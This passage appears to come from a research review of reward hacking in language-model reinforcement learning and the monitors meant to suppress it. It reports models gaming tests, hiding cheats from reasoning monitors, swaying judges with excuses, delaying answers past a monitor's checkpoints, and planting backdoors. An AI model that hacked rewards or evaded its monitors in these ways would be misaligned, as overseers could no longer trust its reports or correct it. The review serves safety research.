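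Four of the remaining 12 attempts succeed, so the average reward is 1/3. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages add up to −4/3 for the ordinary attempts and +4/3 for those that overwrite the tests. Overwriting looks like a good way to solve problems because screening has deleted the failed attempts that used it but kept the failed ordinary attempts. A penalty avoids this by giving each of the eight hacks a reward of 0, the same as an honest failure, so the two groups have equal total advantages.

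In the larger study, Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps with ten seeds, and hacking took over in four of the ten runs with perfect screening. In the run they show in detail, most of the surviving attempts overwrote the tests but did not count as full hacks. The monitor's labels were perfect only for the narrow definition of a hack. If it had flagged every attempt that redefined run_tests(), none of these attempts would have survived.

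### When a penalty is too small

Penalties can fail for a different reason, which *Steering RL Training* traces in the run that went wrong with 90% accurate labels. A caught hack lost its 3 points for passing but kept the half point for format, while a missed one kept all 3.5. On average, a hack therefore earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earned 0.5, less than the average hack. Hacks made up about a fifth of all attempts by step 100, and training kept reinforcing them even though the monitor caught nine in ten. A penalty of 4 points would have reduced the average reward for a hack to −0.1. More generally, hacking earns less than honest failure only if the penalty is larger than the reward for passing divided by the share of hacks that the monitor catches. If the monitor catches half, the penalty must be more than twice the reward, and every false alarm deducts that same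 penalty from an honest attempt.

Whether hacking earns more reward than an honest attempt also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Wong and colleagues put the success rate at about 35% when hacking typically emerges, which makes an honest attempt worth about 1.25 points after allowing for false alarms. By the same calculation, at the 20% success rate from the start of training, an honest attempt is worth 0.8 points, exactly as much as a hack. Hacking earns more on any problem where honest attempts succeed less than 20% of the time.

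Average reward can't be the whole explanation. With 70% accurate labels, hacking should earn a much higher average reward than honest work, but in the first study none of the three penalty runs with those labels went above 20% hacking. The average reward matters only once the model has produced enough hacks for training to act on them, and with a starting hack rate of 0.09%, whether that happens is partly luck.

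Still, rewarding honest attempts more often does help. On a set of easier problems, where the model started with a 49% success rate, hacking took over in 60% of unmonitored runs instead of all of them, and about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training hardly changed the result. When Wu and Tang instead limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, hacking took over sooner with lower limits.

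Screening can fail when the monitor flags too many attempts, because so few are left to learn from that a handful of missed hacks can make up most of them. In one run with the Haiku judge, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much worse at assessing long answers. It flagged nearly everything, the few attempts that got through were almost all hacks, and hacking became dominant within a few steps.

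In this experiment, the model may have been learning to evade the monitor. In the runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. There were too few such runs to be sure, which was one reason for the larger study.

### Errors that a model can learn to use

The 2026 paper tests two monitors that might seem good enough to use, a probe and a larger judge, Qwen3 235B. With a penalty, most runs still ended in hacking. The probe in the first study had worked perfectly, but the researchers trained this one on general examples of deception and flattery, with no hacks from this setting, and it caught only about half of the hacks in a preliminary test. When they trained a probe on hacks from earlier runs, it suppressed hacking again, though on somewhat easier problems. The first study's probe seems to have needed examples of the exact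 behaviour in advance, which a developer facing an unknown loophole wouldn't have.

The new judge was 86% accurate before training, but labels that were randomly wrong 30% of the time did as well or better at both suppressing hacking and preserving the model's coding ability.

Suppose, for example, that two monitors each miss a tenth of all hacks before training. The first misses them at random, so it catches any kind of hack nine times out of ten, whatever the model learns. The second always misses hacks with a neat explanation after the code, which make up a tenth of the total, and catches all the others. A test of accuracy before training would give both monitors the same score. But training reinforces the hacks that the second monitor misses, as with the fake cache in the first section, and they become more common until it misses nearly everything.

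Something similar happened with the Qwen judge, though the pattern was less clear. A section of explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks from unmonitored runs and 29% of hacks from runs with the judge. The share of hacks with remarks admitting that the code was broken or unfinished fell from 42% to 6%, and the judge had been better at catching hacks with such remarks. No single feature had a large effect. Comments and explanations evidently still swayed the judge, even though its instructions told it not to take them at face value.

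The same tricks worked on judges that had played no part in training. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43% over three runs, and the accuracy of three judges from other developers fell by 30–34% on the same attempts. A second judge kept in reserve as an independent check may therefore be nearly as unreliable as the first.

More capable judges held up better during training. All the judges had seemed about equally good beforehand, but the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen but hurt GLM.

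With probes, the researchers could also check whether the model's activations had changed, by giving the same text to the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. In the penalty runs, the model first learned to write hacks that the probe had always been bad at recognising. After hacking had become common, the activations also shifted, and the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was concentrated around the layer that the probe read. The probe influenced training only through the penalty, so the ordinary reward was enough to cause the shift.

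The probe trained on hacks from this setting caused no such shift when the researchers used the same seeds to repeat the runs that had supplied its examples. With new seeds, the shift was at least as large as for the general probe, even though hacking stayed low. An otherwise successful run can evidently weaken the monitor it relies on.

### How much influence to give the monitor

The researchers also varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward. They used penalties proportional to its score, fixed penalties and screening, and they changed the size of the penalty and the threshold for a flag. To compare these set-ups, they divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking had spread.

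Weak penalties did nothing to stop hacking, and the model didn't need to get past the monitor because the reward for hacking outweighed the occasional penalty. Stronger penalties reduced hacking (a correlation of −0.65 between the monitor's influence and the share of runs that failed), but also led to larger shifts in activations under the probe. The second relationship was much weaker, with a correlation of −0.24, so the monitor's influence is a poor predictor of how much evasion a particular run will produce.

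Screening with a probe caused no shift in activations. That fits the GRPO example in direction, since the gap between a caught cheat and a missed one was much smaller with screening. However, the example would predict a weaker effect rather than none. In some runs, hacks still got past the probe through weaknesses it had from the start. When the monitor was a judge instead of a probe, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

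At the other extreme, the monitor can become so important that the task hardly matters. With a proportional penalty at double weight, four runs in ten collapsed into useless answers, such as a line of code that made no attempt at the problem. If the monitor penalises most attempts, including honest ones, an unflagged wrong answer earns more than a flagged one. Training then reinforces answers that escape the flag, and nearly empty answers do so reliably. The paper counts this as evading the monitor, even though these answers contain no hack to hide.

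In one run, the model never took up hacking, but training still made the probe worse at detecting hacks. The researchers had set the probe to flag attempts readily, and at first it flagged about 60% of them, all false alarms. By the end it flagged almost nothing, because the model's activations had shifted in a way that avoided the penalties. When the researchers then tested the probe on known hacks, it caught 48%, down from 89% before training. Judged by its outputs, the run looked like a complete success, but if the model had started hacking later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

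### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues also applied these lessons to two other tasks. In the abstract of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they report that better monitors reduced hacking rates across seeds from 70–100% to 0%. In the later full version, they claim only that some interventions brought hacking down to the level before training.

The medical task also appears in an intermediate version of the work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026). Patients ask questions that suggest a right or wrong diagnosis, and the model earns a full point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. The model learned to agree with the patient. In the other task, the model writes short biographies and earns points for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of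 the writing. The researchers gave the number of facts double weight, and the model learned to make up facts. The share of its claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

The improved set-ups flagged attempts more readily and used easier problems and a stronger judge. They also used probes to screen attempts instead of penalising them.

In the medical task, the original probe had no effect on hacking, while the improved set-up reduced it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The improved judge did about as well. For the biographies, the original judge had no effect, while the improved one reduced hacking by 86 points, which eliminated it. The probe reduced it by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in a test before training, but only about 30% of those that appeared once hacking became common.

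The medical probe was a poor monitor. In testing, it caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of other answers. By the formula in the previous section, filtering once with this probe would only about halve the ratio of hacks to other answers. Even so, combining the filter with easier questions stopped hacking from growing in training. Discarding nearly half of the other answers wastes a lot of computing, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid them, as a penalty would.

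Stopping the hacking didn't fully restore what the model would otherwise have learned. With the best judge, a checker could confirm 32% of the claims in the biographies, compared with 49% after training without the loophole. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods eliminated hacking without some loss of performance. They also tested only one small model, with no chain of thought and with loopholes they understood in advance. A larger model might find subtler ways past a monitor.

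### Fine-tuning on attempts that pass a detector

A developer can also train on surviving attempts without reinforcement learning. In rejection fine-tuning, the model makes many attempts, and the developer keeps those with correct answers and trains the model to imitate them. If a detector first removes suspicious attempts, this becomes the procedure at the end of the previous section, where a new model learned from attempts that had passed both the tests and the monitor.

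Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tried this with Qwen2.5-3B. Their mathematics prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and the model learned to use it while writing plausible working. To find out which solutions were genuine, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. If the model still got the problem right, it hadn't relied on the leak.

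For each attempt, their detector, GRIFT, calculates how some of the model's weights would have to change to make the attempt's reasoning more likely, and compresses the result into a short list of numbers. It then sorts the attempts into two groups with similar numbers. A reviewer, in this case a strong language model, inspects 16 examples from each group and decides which group contains the hacks. GRIFT doesn't judge the text of the reasoning directly. The idea is that two solutions can look equally sensible even though the model arrived at them differently.

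The researchers stopped reinforcement learning early, before hacking had taken over, and fine-tuned the model on correct attempts that they selected in one of three ways. One was at random, and another was GRIFT. The third was an existing detector called TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at various points to see how early the model can already give the answer. The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved genuinely:

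| Training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the leak | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the leak | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct attempts | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on attempts that TRACE selected | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned on attempts that GRIFT selected | 37.1% | 23.3% |

Of the mathematics attempts that GRIFT kept, 88% passed the test that replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, compared with 71% for TRACE. So about one in eight of the attempts GRIFT kept still depended on the leak, and the model was trained to imitate those too. After training, it genuinely solved more problems, but its accuracy with the leaked answer available also rose slightly, from 42.0% to 45.7%.

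In coding, whether fine-tuning helped depended on the detector. Fine-tuning on attempts selected by TRACE left the model worse at genuine solutions than before, and no better than a model trained on random correct attempts. Its accuracy with the leak available rose from 49.5% to 67.2%, apparently because it had learned to rely more on the leak. With GRIFT, this accuracy fell to 32.8%.

The method also improved results on multiple-choice logic questions, where the model can earn a reward by guessing. Test accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.5% with GRIFT, compared with 48.3% for random selection. The prompts did not leak the answers, so the gain came from filtering out correct guesses with bad reasoning.

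Because Wang and colleagues selected the attempts once and then trained on them, their model had no chance to adapt to the detector, whereas Qwen3-4B adapted over hundreds of updates. The timing of the screening also matters, because GRIFT becomes less reliable when more than about 90% of attempts are hacks. It sorts attempts into two groups and tends to make the groups closer to equal in size. By then there are also few genuine solutions left to learn from.

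## Rewards that clean up the visible reasoning but not the behaviour

Wong and colleagues experimented on a model that wrote no chain of thought, so they could only observe changes in its code and activations. A model that writes out its reasoning can also escape a penalty by continuing to cheat without mentioning it. Researchers call it obfuscated reward hacking when the cheating continues but the signs the monitor looks for disappear.

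In the experiment usually cited, from March 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model during reinforcement learning for reasoning that a monitor found suspicious. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026), such a penalty can suppress the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

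Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tried to work out when this happens. They compared the reward a model gets for its reasoning with the reward it gets for the outcome, and classed the two as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict.

The meeting-room problem from the first section illustrates all three. Suppose passing the ten tests earns the model 1 point. A bonus for working through a small example by hand would be aligned with that reward, because doing so tends to produce correct code. A bonus for writing in full sentences would be orthogonal, because full sentences don't affect the test results. A 1-point penalty whenever the reasoning mentions copying the expected answers would be in conflict with the reward if copying them were the easiest way to pass.

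If one in five honest attempts solves the problem, an honest attempt earns 0.2 points on average. A cheat earns 1 point for passing the tests, but loses it if the model mentions the cheat. If the model occasionally happens to cheat without mentioning it, those attempts score best, and GRPO makes them more likely.

Whether the rewards conflict therefore depends on both the task and the monitor. If the tests were so thorough that no table of answers could pass them, the model would earn no extra reward by leaving such a table out of its visible reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues tested conflicting rewards on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Zhou and Tao summarise the findings as showing that such rewards can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it.

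A bonus for short reasoning is hard to place in this scheme because it doesn't reward the model for hiding anything, but it can still remove information that a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to answer science questions correctly with less reasoning, a task that gave it nothing to conceal. A language-model judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether an unaided person can follow it). On one set of questions, the combined score fell slightly, from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200.

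### A coding task where the hacking came back

An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), built a conflict of this kind from MBPP problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given a programming task and two unit tests, and earned the task reward if its code passed both. A third, hidden test showed whether the code solved the problem or only handled the two visible cases. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a few examples of test hacking, to make sure it would try both approaches. A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning but not the code, and the model earned extra reward when the monitor judged that it wasn't hacking.

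For about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, this seemed to work, and the model hacked less. Then it learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted and went back to hacking. A developer who had stopped training at step 400 would have reported a success. The 400-step figure won't transfer to other set-ups, since it depends on the prior fine-tuning, the strength of the reward and the monitor. But three other models behaved similarly on the same task.

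For their later paper, Anwar and colleagues repeated this training and chose a version of the model that was particularly good at concealment. It hacked in 86.3% of attempts. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other attempts, so by the ratio formula in the second section, discarding everything it flagged would have slightly increased the share of hacks.

### When the grader sees only the output

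A model's visible reasoning can become obfuscated even if the monitor never sees it and training uses only the monitor's verdicts on the output, a precaution OpenAI had recommended. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows this and describes two ways it can happen.

One is generalisation. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns in one can spread to the other. If a developer penalises code comments that admit to copying the tests, the model may stop admitting this in its reasoning too.

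The other comes from the order in which a model writes. Each token depends on the ones before it, so innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking output. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model cheats on every attempt and admits it in half of its chains of thought. Its code looks clean enough to pass the output monitor 40% of the time after an admission and 80% of the time otherwise. Out of 100 attempts, the monitor approves 20 with an admission and 40 without, so two thirds of the approved attempts contain no admission, even though the monitor had no access to the reasoning.

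If a new model copied the approved attempts exactly, the odds of clean reasoning would double from 1:1 to 2:1. After another round they would be 4:1, and after ten rounds about 1,000:1. Reinforcement learning changes the model much less at each step, but in the same direction.

Drori and colleagues introduce two mitigations for these problems. They report a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, meaning that at least one improved and neither got worse.

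Reasoning can also become uninformative when no monitor is used in training. Anwar and colleagues tested this with hard mathematics problems and a flawed answer checker that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. They also trained a model to translate theorems into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and rewarded any translation that compiled, so the model could earn the reward with a trivial statement such as "true is true".

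On both tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the researchers used it only for measurement. The model wrote reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward slowed the growth of hacking but increased concealment.

Training against the monitor made the reasoning more misleading, but the judge often gave it higher ratings for coverage because it looked more complete. On the mathematics problems, coverage was 2.13 out of 4 after training on the task reward alone and 3.27 after training against the monitor as well. On MBPP, it rose from 0.81 to 1.67. This is probably because full, plausible working hides misbehaviour well. It is a reason to be careful with any score based on how complete the reasoning looks, including the one in the experiment on shorter reasoning.

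The same thing happened in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, described in the first section. In one task, a model compared pairs of answers that people had liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude, and received the highest reward for giving Gemini a score of 0.9 and Claude 0.1. All three models learned to favour Gemini in at least 93% of cases, but their reasoning rarely mentioned any preference between the two. A more capable monitor caught no more of these hacks.

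In their coding task, the model earned a reward for passing some but not all of the ten tests. In some runs, the reasoning included a draft of the faulty code, which a monitor could check. In other runs, which used the same two models and differed only in the random seed, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

The researchers stopped training when the reward levelled off, which took 120 steps for the word-limit task, 250 for the comparisons and 800 for coding. Detection stayed low throughout training while hacking increased, so for the most part there were never any signs to remove, and the step counts don't measure how long a model needs to learn concealment. Detection was low even without an outright contradiction between prompt and reward. When the researchers deleted the word limit from the prompt but still rewarded long answers, the models' average monitorability score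 was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.21 they scored with the limit.

### Does concealment carry over to other tasks?

A model that learns to conceal a cheat punished in training may also conceal its behaviour on other tasks, so a developer can't assume that its reasoning is reliable there. Mitrani Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscation learned when training judges only outputs can generalise to tasks that weren't in the training. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports a similar result when the reasoning itself is penalised. Models learned to replace the penalised text with a code that served the same purpose, and they applied the code to cases they hadn't seen before.

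*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It tested models that another group had trained to hack rewards, using a different coding task in which a monitor had to detect from the reasoning when the model had switched to another software library. For OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the detection rate fell from 75% after 20 steps of training to 25% by step 1,200. For GPT-OSS, it stayed between 88% and 94%. The study used few checkpoints and small samples, and OLMo switched libraries less often as training went on, so the 25% rests on even fewer cases. The researchers call the results illustrative.

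Improved ability, which lets a model do the task with less reasoning, can't fully explain why its reasoning becomes less informative during training. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) compared training incentives while controlling for accuracy, and Zhou and Tao report that rewards for misleading a monitor still made the models harder to monitor. Rewarding a model for helping the monitor is apparently less effective. Anwar and colleagues describe the gains from this in the same study as limited and inconsistent, perhaps because a verdict of right or wrong gives the model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

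### Training that leaves the reasoning informative

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning harder to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. In most of their tests, they added a hint to a question and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. The score is the share of affected attempts the monitor catches times the share of unaffected attempts it clears, so catching 80% and clearing 90% would give 0.72.

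Within the first 300 steps, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 on average, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. The early figures somewhat overstate the improvement because they compare the starting model with the best point in those 300 steps. Training on instruction-following exercises helped most, while training one of the models on science questions made its reasoning on coding questions much less informative.

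These results are compatible with Yan and Hewitt's, because Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers and didn't build in a loophole. A model that earns its reward by doing the stated task has no incentive to do one thing and write another. The gains may be superficial, however. Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, and found no sign that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning.

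Stronger contrary evidence comes from misbehaviour that, unlike the fake cache, takes some thought. In Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to solve programming problems and also plant a backdoor in each solution, meaning a rare input that makes the program give a wrong result. The researchers tried to help the model evade detection by describing the evaluation in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on reasoning that they had paraphrased to look harmless, and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for going undetected.

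They trained three versions. The first faced a monitor that saw only the finished code, with the comments removed. It reasoned at length about how to insert backdoors, and produced more successful ones with nearly every doubling of the reasoning's length. The second faced a monitor that also saw the reasoning. This version mostly gave up on subtlety and tried to persuade the monitor, for instance by presenting a hard-coded special case with the words "Let me refine the code to handle edge cases". The monitor that saw only the code didn't read these excuses and still caught the backdoors.

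The third version had to get past both monitors, and longer reasoning didn't help it. The researchers' explanation is that the model can't reason in a way that both helps it plant a backdoor and looks innocent. When they left the comments in the code, so that the output monitor could read excuses too, the model went back to persuasion.

The experiment confirms that a model can learn to fool a reasoning monitor. It also suggests that models can easily learn to omit a confession or add an excuse, but that disguising the thinking a task requires is much harder. According to Anthropic, the hacks in OpenAI's 2025 study probably needed little reasoning, which would explain why that model could stop mentioning them. Other work that Anthropic cites also suggests that necessary reasoning is hard to disguise. When researchers taught models to reason in cipher, the models' success rate on honest tasks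 fell from 66.6% to 37.6%.

Anthropic also ran a simpler test, which rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that a classifier couldn't recognise as mathematics or English. The model never learned to reason effectively in illegible text in up to 4,000 training steps. It got past a weak classifier by putting a lot of gibberish before readable working. This didn't work against a better classifier, and the model found no alternative even after training for ten times as long as it had needed to get past the weak one.

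These results don't rule out disguised reasoning in larger training runs. Anthropic's experiments used several orders of magnitude less computing power than a commercial run, and the company explicitly doesn't recommend training against reasoning monitors based on these results. The monitors' task was also easier in one respect than in ordinary use, because they had to estimate the probability of a backdoor specifically, while the type of misbehaviour isn't normally known in advance. Sonnet 3.7 did well in the CoT-Control tests described earlier, so the failure wasn't due to unusually poor control over its reasoning. But GPT-6 Astra has since shown far more control and may not fail in the same way.

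### Making the reasoning informative again

Some researchers have tried to reverse the damage by rewarding the model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. Anwar and colleagues estimate this for each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts at the same prompt:

I = log p(output given its own reasoning) − log (average of p(output given each attempt's reasoning))

The flawed mathematics task can illustrate this with four attempts instead of the 16 in the experiment. In one, the model writes that any negative number will pass and answers −1. That answer has a probability of 0.9 after this reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning in each of the other three attempts. The average is 0.3, so I is log 3, or about 1.1. If the model instead writes ordinary working in all four attempts, and −1 has a probability of 0.9 after each, the average is also 0.9 and I is zero. The reward therefore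 favours reasoning that distinguishes a hack from an honest attempt, although the developer never has to define a hack. However, the value of I would also be zero if the model openly announced the trick in all four attempts, so the reward would not favour open reasoning in that case.

The average value of I over many attempts estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. Anwar and colleagues prove that a related quantity, J, limits every monitor. J is the amount of information the reasoning carries about whether the output is a hack, beyond what the prompt reveals. Reading the reasoning can improve the accuracy of even a perfect monitor by at most √(2J). With J at 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. This limit may be why the more capable monitor didn't help with the hidden preference for Gemini. However, the reward covers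 information about the whole output, which the model could increase without revealing any more about hacking.

Adding this reward while still using the monitor's verdicts worked fairly well in practice. Hacking on MBPP disappeared over the course of training, and it never became established on the mathematics problems. On the Lean task, the model hacked less but didn't stop.

In their later paper, Anwar and colleagues tried to repair the model that had learned to hide nearly all its hacks. They rewarded it for informative reasoning, without using any monitor's verdicts. In one variant, they also limited how much the model's code could change for a given piece of reasoning, partly to stop it from giving familiar phrases a private meaning.

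| MBPP model | Hacks | Genuine solutions | Hacks flagged | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative reasoning rewarded | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Unflagged hacks fell from 85% of all attempts to about 5% without the limit and 17% with it. Without the limit, though, about two thirds of attempts neither solved the problem nor hacked, and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of the attempts that weren't hacks. Even with the limit, the monitor missed most of the remaining hacks.

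A model could game such a reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps and told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of attempts, which reassures the researchers. But whether the model meant to exploit the reward matters little if copying earns it, and a repeated answer gives a monitor little information about how the model arrived at it.

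After one training run, Yan and Hewitt gave a language model a selection of attempts with their rewards and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. The guess might be that answers scored well when they exceeded the word limit. They then trained the original model again, adding the guess to the prompt for half of the attempts but leaving it out when they updated the weights. In its reasoning, the model learned to state the real aim of its training, with phrases such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

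The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, while the average hacking rate changed little, at 79% instead of 87%. This is almost the reverse of obfuscation, since the model still hacked but the signs of hacking returned. The method also increased false alarms, especially on the comparison task. There, the model was instructed, in the description of the correct reward, to aim for a tie regardless of answer quality, and the monitor flagged this as a hack.

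## The same low monitor score with and without widespread cheating

A falling monitor score during training can mean less cheating or only better-hidden cheating. Zhou and Tao trained a model several times against the same monitor. In some runs the model rarely cheated, and in others it cheated almost all the time. The median final monitor score was the same for both groups.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and MBPP's short Python exercises, in a setting adapted from the Obfuscation Atlas, which the next section covers. Each prompt included one test, and the model earned its reward by passing it. Two more tests per problem were hidden and did not affect the reward. For example, if a function should return the larger of two numbers and the visible test expects 7 for the inputs 3 and 7, the model can write "return 7", which passes that test and fails the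 hidden ones. Human reviewers examined 126 cheats from an unmonitored run and found that 82% were of this kind.

Zhou and Tao tested three monitors, each in three runs with different random seeds, and compared them with one run that had no monitor. Each run lasted 120 steps, with eight attempts at every prompt. They then examined 128 attempts from each finished model.

### How early the model settles on an answer

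The main monitor estimates how early in its reasoning the model settles on its final answer, rather than looking for suspicious phrases. The idea comes from TRACE, one of the detectors in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that cheating is often easier than solving the task, so a cheating model can often earn the reward even if its reasoning is cut short.

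TRACE needs a grader to check the model's early answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, instead compared early answers with the model's own final answer. They gave a small Qwen model 50 school mathematics problems, with and without a hint that contained the answer. The model typically settled on its answer 73% of the way through its reasoning without the hint, and 3% of the way through with it.

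Zhou and Tao's version cuts the reasoning at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length. At each cut, the model has to write its code immediately, four times, and the monitor counts how many of the four programs are identical to the final one apart from spacing. The score is a weighted average of the share that match at each cut. If the model intended to write "return 7" from the start, all 20 early programs might match, for a score of 1. If 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4 programs matched at the five cuts, the score would be about 0.36. A version of the monitor that needs less compute uses only the 25% cut.

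The penalty in training depends on how an attempt's score compares with the others in its group of eight:

penalty = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group, or 0 if this is negative

If seven attempts score 0 and the eighth scores 1, the eighth is roughly two and a half standard deviations above the average. It would get the same penalty if it scored 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If all eight have the same score, whether 0 or 1, none is penalised. The penalty therefore rewards an attempt for settling on an answer later than the others in its group, which is different from solving the problem.

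### The test before training

Before training against the monitors, Zhou and Tao tested them on 256 attempts from late in an unmonitored run. Half were cheats and half had passed the hidden tests. They measured AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen cheat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest attempt, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the catch rates in earlier sections, AUROC doesn't depend on the developer's threshold for flagging an attempt.

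An activation probe scored 0.775, the five-cut monitor 0.751 and the single-cut monitor 0.732. All three passed the test, which required a score of at least 0.65 and a confidence interval entirely above 0.5. A language-model judge that read the problem, the reasoning and the code scored 0.505 and failed. It gave nearly everything a high suspicion score, averaging 0.96 for cheats and 0.95 for honest attempts. Zhou and Tao didn't train against it, so the experiment can't show whether a monitor that fails such a test might still be useful in training.

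The confidence intervals of the three that passed overlap almost completely, so their ranking means little. Each would order about one pair in four incorrectly.

### Opposite outcomes from the same set-up

In the table, a cheat is an attempt that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. Attempts counted in neither percentage column failed the visible test. The median score comes from the single-cut monitor for the three runs that used it and from the five-cut monitor for all the others.

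| Monitor used in training | Cheats | Passed all tests | Median score | Cheating took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% | 1 | Step 54 |
| Five-cut, seed 0 | 16% | 42% | 0 | No |
| Five-cut, seed 1 | 94% | 1% | 0 | Step 40 |
| Five-cut, seed 2 | 88% | 3% | 0 | Step 96 |
| Single-cut, seed 0 | 93% | 1% | 0 | Step 54 |
| Single-cut, seed 1 | 13% | 30% | 0 | No |
| Single-cut, seed 2 | 9% | 34% | 0 | No |
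| Probe, seed 0 | 95% | 1% | 1 | Step 28 |
| Probe, seed 1 | 97% | 1% | 1 | Step 58 |
| Probe, seed 2 | 96% | 1% | 1 | Step 49 |

All six runs with the five-cut and single-cut monitors ended with a median score of exactly 0. For the five-cut monitor, none of the 20 early programs matched the final one in at least half of the attempts. Yet the model cheated in 16% of attempts with one seed and in 94% and 88% with the other two. The single-cut runs also divided into some with much less cheating and some with widespread cheating. Across both monitors, cheats made up between 21% and 30% of the attempts that passed the visible test in the three better runs, and about 97% or more in the other three.

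Average scores were no more helpful. In the five-cut runs, they were all between 0.014 and 0.019. In the single-cut runs, the average was 0.020 where cheating had become widespread and 0.127 and 0.154 where it hadn't, so a developer who kept the run with the lowest average would have kept the worst model. The average penalty in the training logs wouldn't have helped either. It was between 0.17 and 0.26 in all six runs, as expected, because the formula only compares attempts within a group.

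In the three runs where cheating took over, nearly every attempt began with general remarks about the task or a plan for solving it. These openings delayed the answer until after the monitor's last measurement, and the model then cheated as before. Similar openings appeared in two of the probe runs without lowering the score, so the wording alone wasn't enough and the answer also had to come late.

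Zhou and Tao's format rules made this easier, because they required at least 200 characters and 40 words of reasoning, which gave the model room for filler. Some such rule was probably necessary, though. In one of TRACE's coding tests, Wang and colleagues found that a small model learned to cheat without writing any reasoning, which left nothing to cut.

A score of 0 can also have an innocent cause. There is usually only one short way to write "return 7", but many ways to write a real solution, so an early program can be correct and still fail to match the final one. This may explain some of the low scores in the better runs.

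In those runs, the model doesn't seem to have avoided cheating by giving up on the task. Zhou and Tao read 30 attempts from each run that had failed the visible test, and judged 88 of the 90 attempts to be real tries at a general solution. But the model cheated in 9–16% of attempts, and it might have cheated more with further training. In one of the other runs, cheating didn't become widespread until step 96 of 120.

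### What the step numbers date

Zhou and Tao date the takeover to the first of five consecutive steps in which fewer than 10% of attempts passed the hidden tests. They chose this rule after seeing the results, but eight variants with other thresholds and numbers of steps divided the runs the same way.

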